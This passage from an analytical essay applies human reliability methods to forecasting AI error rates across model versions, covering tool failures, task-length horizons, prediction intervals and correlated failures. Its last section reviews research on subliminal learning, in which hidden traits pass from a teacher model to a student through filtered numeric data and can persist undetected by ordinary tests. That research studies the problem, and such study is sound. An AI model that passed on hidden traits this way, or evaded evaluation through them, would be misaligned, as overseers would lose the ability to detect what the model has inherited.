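For Llama 3.1 the ratio is either 1.2 or 1.4, because two models tied at its overall score of 57.1%. The extra request caused more failures than rewording in both old and new models, but its relative effect was greater in the better models. The Gemini error ratios show the same pattern. These ratios compare one condition with another rather than with an unchanged prompt, so they are better evidence of a weight's direction than of its size.

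A request to leave blank lines is also only a mild distraction. A page of irrelevant history in a medical record might have a very different effect, because the model has to separate the relevant facts from the rest.

Neither study varied the length of the input by itself. A fair test would ask several versions the same question in short and long texts that contain the same relevant facts. There is reason to expect the effect of length on error rates to change between versions, because developers deliberately change how a network draws on earlier parts of a long document, whereas an employer cannot redesign an operator's short-term memory. An old version's trouble with long documents might therefore be a poor guide to its successor's, although testing the successor for the same trouble would still be sensible.

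### Faulty tools

Tool failures are the clearest example of a condition that raised the error rate of one version but not the next. On the airline tasks, they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate from 41% to 54% (a weight of 1.32) but did not raise Gemini 3.5 Flash's. On GAIA, they raised GPT-5.2's error rate from 67% to 79% (a weight of 1.19) but did not raise GPT-5.5's. For the two Gemini Pro versions, the weights were between 1.00 and 1.09 on both sets of tasks, too small to support much of a conclusion.

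Someone who gave tool failures a weight of 1.3 because of Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been too pessimistic about its successor. That mistake would have led to excess caution, but being too optimistic could do harm. A developer whose old version recovered from every failed tool might skip testing for recovery in a new version that doesn't recover.

These weights probably disappear because models can learn to recover from faults. When a search fails, an agent can try again, use another source, or wrongly conclude that there is nothing to find. Once a developer has trained a model to retry, most temporary faults cause a short delay instead of an error. Plants similarly give people written procedures for known equipment failures. In both cases, the weight reflects training as much as the underlying mind or network.

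Changes to the format of the data had less uniform effects. They raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate by a factor of 1.22 on the airline tasks and had no effect on 3.5 Flash. In OpenAI's models, the factor rose from 1.16 for GPT-5.2 to 1.31 for GPT-5.5, although the newer model still made far fewer errors in total. Rabanser and colleagues tried only a few kinds of disruption and note that they left out common ones, such as a database moving to a new structure. The good results with faulty tools may not extend to those.

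On GAIA, robustness was not systematically related to task difficulty, so models that coped with changed conditions on easy questions generally coped on hard ones too. If that holds elsewhere, any of these weights would be easier to use, because a developer could measure a condition's effect on short, cheap tasks and apply it to expensive ones. The effect would have to be expressed as the share of accuracy kept, since the error ratio would still change with difficulty.

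### Length of the task

Longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong, so length is the condition most likely to affect every model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, bases its best-known measure on task length. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

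METR reported in 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was only a quarter to a fifth as long, but it had doubled at about the same pace. The curve relating success to task length must therefore have kept roughly the same shape as it stretched. This may be the most encouraging result for forecasting, because it suggests that the horizon alone captures most of what changes between versions.

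The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in 2025. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task requires, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The probability of success on a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

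Even if this law held exactly for every version, the weight for task length would change between them. Doubling a task's length changes the success rate from S to S², so the error ratio is (1 − S²)/(1 − S) = 1 + S. For a model with a one-hour horizon, going from a half-hour task to a one-hour task raises the error rate from 29% to 50%, a ratio of 1.71. For a successor with a four-hour horizon, the same change raises it from 8% to 16%, a ratio of 1.92. Requiring stable error ratios is therefore too strict a test of whether evidence transfers, because it would imply that the effect of length had not carried over even though both models follow the same law.

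GAIA gives newer but less precise evidence. Its three levels run from questions that need one tool to plans with many actions. Rabanser and colleagues found that every model did worse on the harder levels, and that the gap between the strongest and weakest models widened substantially at the top level. A constant failure rate per step would produce this pattern. Two models that get each step right 99% and 95% of the time differ by only 4 points on a single step, but over 20 steps they succeed 82% and 36% of the time. However, the hardest questions may also be harder at each step, and Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on them, so this is weak evidence for Ord's law in particular.

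METR's own figures don't quite fit the law either. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's figures put it at a quarter or a fifth. The measured curve is flatter, so models fail more often on short tasks than the law predicts, and less often on long ones. This may be because an agent that has worked for an hour without failing has usually understood the task, so its later steps are less likely to fail than its first ones. Models that learn to notice and correct their own mistakes could also change the shape of the curve, and then it could no longer be predicted from past versions.

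The difference matters most to a developer who wants to replace long trials with short ones. Suppose a new version fails 8.3% of half-hour tasks. Ord's law gives it a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A curve of the kind METR fits, with the proportions METR measured, gives it between 41% and 50%. All these forecasts rely on short tests for the new version's ability and on older models for the shape of the curve. The developer could find out which shape is closer with a few dozen eight-hour trials, far fewer than it would need to measure the success rate at every length.

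## Whether model versions form a population one can sample

A developer who uses old versions to forecast a new version's error rate treats the old ones as a sample and assumes that the new one comes from the same population. Human reliability analysts do the same with operators, but their assumption is easier to justify because there are many operators, they grew up and studied separately, and the population they come from changes slowly. A model family may have only five or ten versions, each descends from earlier ones, and developers change each one on purpose.

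### One version is one draw

In an invented example, a developer has tested five model versions on one task enough to know their error rates almost exactly. In order of release, the rates are 10 to the powers −2.0, −2.3, −1.8, −2.6 and −2.1, so they range from 0.25% to 1.6%. The developer wants a range that will probably contain the sixth version's rate.

Error rates tend to differ by multiples, so it is easier to work with the powers. If these follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is:

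m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here m is the mean of the powers, s is their standard deviation and k is the number of versions. The multiplier t is larger when k is small, because a few versions give a poor estimate of the spread. The steps are:

1. The mean of the five powers is −2.16.
2. Their squared differences from the mean add up to 0.372. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.305.
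3. For five versions t is 2.776, so the interval extends 2.776 × 0.305 × 1.095 = 0.93 on either side of the mean.
4. The power for the sixth version should therefore lie between −3.09 and −1.23, which means an error rate between 0.0008 and 0.06.

The highest plausible rate is about 70 times the lowest. With the same mean and standard deviation, the interval depends on the number of versions or people as follows:

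| Members of the population already measured | 95% prediction interval for the next one |
|---|---|
| 2 | From one in 8 million to certain failure |
| 3 | 0.0002 to 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.0008 to 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.0013 to 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.0017 to 0.028 |

An analyst with records of 100 operators can use the last row. Nearly all of the remaining width comes from real differences between operators, so records of thousands more operators would hardly reduce it.

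More tests of the same five versions wouldn't help either. A million tests of the first version would put its error rate between 0.0098 and 0.0102, but they wouldn't measure how much versions differ. Even if the developer knew that the standard deviation was 0.305, a forecast of the next version's error rate from this version alone would run from 0.0014 to 0.07. That is about as uncertain as an estimate based on one failure in 100 tests, so the other 999,900 tests would add almost nothing to the forecast.

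A common way to discount old evidence doesn't solve this problem. A 2007 NRC report, *The Employment of Empirical Data and Bayesian Methods in Human Reliability Analysis*, suggests giving partly relevant data a weight between 0 and 1, which in effect counts only that fraction of the trials. In the example, the right weight would be about 0.0001. If the developer ran 100 million tests instead, it would have to be 0.000001. A developer who chose a weight once and kept testing would eventually become far too confident about the next version.

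Analysts can make the same mistake with people. The NRC report cites an experiment at Halden in which eight crews each went through eight scenarios without failing at a particular activity. If the 64 trials were independent, one could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 4.6%. But if some crews are reliable and others are not, eight reliable crews in a row would still be consistent with up to 31% of all crews being unreliable.

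In *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data*, Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) simulated crews whose error probabilities mostly lay between 2.5% and 10%. After 1,000 observations, pooling all the data gave a range of 4.6% to 7.1%, which is a good estimate of the average but too narrow for any particular crew. Their own method, which allows for differences between crews and tasks, gave 1.1% to 14%.

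The table also assumes more data than human reliability analysts have, because nobody knows the individual error rates of 100 operators. Greco and colleagues assumed one attempt per crew, since it is very hard to collect repeated attempts at exactly the same task by the same crew. Single attempts can't show how much crews differ. If every crew fails 5% of the time, the results look the same as if half the crews fail 1% of the time and half fail 9%. Analysts of human error therefore have a few trials from each of many people, while AI developers have many trials of a few versions.

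### A population without random sampling

Nobody draws model versions at random, so one might object that the formula doesn't apply to them. Medical statisticians face a similar objection when they combine studies of a treatment. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, reject the idea that studies are a random sample from a larger collection, because researchers design each study in light of earlier ones. They assume only that the studies' effects are exchangeable.

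Predicting the next case is more uncertain than estimating the average. In 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, the average deficit was between 0.19 and 0.53 standard deviations. The prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so a new study might find no deficit.

Their interval is slightly wider than the one used above, because each study measures its effect imprecisely. Applied to the five versions, it would run from 0.0006 to 0.08. Both calculations assume a normal distribution, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* also points out. Five versions are far too few to check this assumption. Without it, Higgins and colleagues note, one can only say that at least 95% of cases lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, rather than about two. For the sixth version, that range would run from 0.0002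 to 0.2, even if the estimated spread were exactly right.

A larger difficulty than the lack of random sampling is that developers usually mean each version to be better than the last.

### Trends and new methods

Suppose the same five error rates had fallen steadily, with powers of −1.8, −2.0, −2.1, −2.3 and −2.6 in order of release. The mean and standard deviation are unchanged, so the formula still gives 0.0008 to 0.06. But a straight line through the five powers falls by 0.19 per release and reaches −2.73 for the sixth version, an error rate of 0.0019, with a prediction interval of 0.0010 to 0.0035.

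The first interval is wrong here because it does not account for the order of release, which is plainly informative. Higgins and colleagues would let the analyst adjust for the trend first, so only the distances from the trend line have to be exchangeable. The forecast then depends on the trend continuing for one more release, and five data points are weak evidence that it will.

A new training method can make both forecasts wrong. On Hagendorff and colleagues' reasoning puzzles, the three GPT-3 models had error rates of 85%, 85% and 95%, which would have given a prediction interval of 64% to 100% for the next model. ChatGPT-3.5's rate was 41%. The differences between the GPT-3 models gave no indication of how training for conversation, or whatever else changed, would affect the error rate. A prediction interval covers only a new case in similar conditions, as *Assessing the properties of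 the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* specifies, and a new training method changes the conditions.

Populations of operators also change, but gradually. If a plant replaces 5% of its operators each year, more than three-quarters of the original operators will still be there after five years. The 2007 NRC report says that simple methods over 25 years old still seemed adequate for routine errors, such as failing to restore equipment after maintenance. By contrast, DeepSeek made ten releases in nineteen months, and each could replace every copy of the previous one overnight.

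Frequent releases help by providing more draws. Ten versions would narrow the interval in the invented example to between 0.0013 and 0.037. But the developer has to test all ten on the same task, and outsiders can't test versions that a company has withdrawn. Releases only weeks apart are also likely to be light updates of one network, so they probably don't count as ten separate draws.

### The same model in every seat

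For a plant with rotating crews, the average error rate matters most, because good and bad crews take turns. A service that runs one model everywhere has that model's error rate, which may be higher or lower than the average across versions.

Suppose people and model versions both follow the distribution in the example, and its mean and spread are known. The average error rate is then about 0.9%. A company that hires 100 operators and gives them 100,000 tasks can expect about 890 errors, and probably between 740 and 1,030. If one new model version does all the work, the expected number is the same, but the probable range is 175 to 2,740. Unlike hiring more operators, running more copies of the model does not make the total more predictable.

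Copies may also fail on the same cases. If a version misreads one way of writing dates, every hospital that uses it will misread those dates, perhaps on the same day. Having a second copy check the first is then of little use. If a model fails on 1% of cases and each failure is independent, the second copy will get 99% of the failed cases right, but if the model always fails on the same 1%, the second copy will get none of them right. Real models fall between these extremes, since the same version sometimes changes its answer.

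A panel of different models may be less varied than one would hope. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) gave sixteen models fifteen cases in which no answer was uniquely correct. By its measure of diversity, the panel was equivalent to 1.69 independent voices on average, compared with 1.43 for one model asked repeatedly. These figures measure agreement rather than error, but they suggest that replacing copies of one model with a mixed panel may remove only part of the risk that all the models fail together.

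The strongest point in AI's favour is that a company can keep one version and test it far more than anyone could test a person. After a million tests in realistic conditions, the company would know a 1% error rate to within about 2% of its value. An operator doing one test a minute would need about eight years of full-time work to complete as many, and would change over that time. As long as the company keeps the version and its setup fixed, it doesn't need a population of versions to sample. It knows more about that version than any plant knows about its crews, and loses this advantage only when it upgrades.

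### Counting relatives

Climate scientists have for years had to decide how much to trust agreement between related models. Some of their models are newer versions of others from the same institute, as *ClimateSet* (2023) notes of the Norwegian models NorESM1 and NorESM2. Others come from different institutes but share a component, such as the simulation of the atmosphere. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) argues that the spread between such models probably understates the real uncertainty because the models share defects. One remedy is to keep only a subset of models that one can judge exchangeable, as *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) does. An AI developer that kept one version from each independent line might have very few versions left.

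Instead of discarding relatives, an analyst can work out how many independent models they are worth. If the error rates of n versions all correlate with one another at ρ, the effective number for estimating the population's mean is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an invented correlation of 0.8 between versions, five versions are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to no more than 1.25. Biologists have the same problem with species that share ancestors. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (2008) shows that the effective sample size usually has an upper limit, however many species one adds. In one calculation in *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015), fifteen species whose traits drift at random are equivalent to about four independent ones.

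Relatedness makes some forecasts better and others worse. Suppose that, across all models, the powers have a standard deviation of 0.3, that versions in one family correlate at 0.8, and that the developer knows both figures. It then forecasts a new model's error rate from five existing versions:

| Relationship between the models | 95% range around the forecast |
|---|---|
| The five versions and the new model all belong to one family | Within a factor of 1.9 |
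| All six models are unrelated | Within a factor of 4.4 |
| The five versions belong to one family and the new model does not | Within a factor of 6.3 |

Evidence therefore carries over best within a family. But a developer that had seen only this family would observe a standard deviation of about 0.13 and might assume that all models vary this little. It would then expect the unrelated model to fall within a factor of 1.9 too. When five models in a family have similar error rates, they are good evidence about a sixth model in that family, but together they provide little more evidence about models in general than a single model would.

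Human operators also come in something like families. The 2007 NRC report, which drew on visits to five American plants, found large differences in how their crews worked. In some plants the supervisor led everyone through the procedure step by step, while in others the operators followed their own action cards and reported afterwards. A hundred operators from one plant therefore count as fewer than a hundred independent samples when forecasting errors at another plant. But an analyst can collect data from more plants, and no plant trains its operators by having them copy another plant's crews.

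### What models inherit from each other

Developers train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits unrelated to the content of the outputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

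Cloud and colleagues found this in several OpenAI models and in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it did not appear between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. If teacher and student have the same starting weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's have moved, whatever the outputs are about.

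Later work disagrees about how far this depends on shared weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer even between unrelated models. They used small models whose training history they knew, and compared each student with control students that learned from an unbiased teacher. The table lists how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students. The Pythia models all learned from the same text, so the researchers varied its order, but for OLMo they varied the text itself.

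| What teacher and student share | Pythia students above all controls | Median rise (points) | OLMo students above all controls | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are the same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Order of the text (Pythia) or the text (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Using the same model makes by far the largest difference. Shared starting weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, where two models with nothing in common did just as well. Tang and colleagues also tried a richer form of distillation, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from different developers. A model distilled from a rival company's model may therefore acquire some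 of its quirks, making the two less independent than one would expect from their names.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights rather than a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues still observed it when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 13% without them.

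A trait can nevertheless last for many generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained chains of ten models, each a fresh copy of one base model trained on numbers its predecessor had generated. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, so after the first step each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate. Two of the three chains started from teachers chosen because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so other chains might lose the trait sooner. When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity still showed traces of the preference. An ordinary test could therefore miss an inherited trait.

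*Beyond Owls* tests whether a student model can pick up a skill from its teacher, which is closer to an error rate than a fondness for owls is. It trained a teacher to imitate a small random network, an ability the student lacked, then trained the student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary requests. The paper concludes that learned skills can pass between models in this way. If skills can, some weaknesses probably can too, which would be a reason to expect a model to share failures with the model that taught it, and to give less weight to agreement between the two.

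Applying such a discount requires knowing which models descend from which. *PhyloLM* (2024) built a family tree of language models and used it to predict their benchmark scores, with mixed results. On one test of general knowledge, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.93 for Qwen models, 0.49 for Mistral models and 0.08 for Pythia models. Published histories can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues discovered that a set of Pythia models released as having different starting weights had the same ones, so the researchers had to train new models for their comparison. Customers choosing between two commercial models usually know much less about the models' ancestry than these researchers did.
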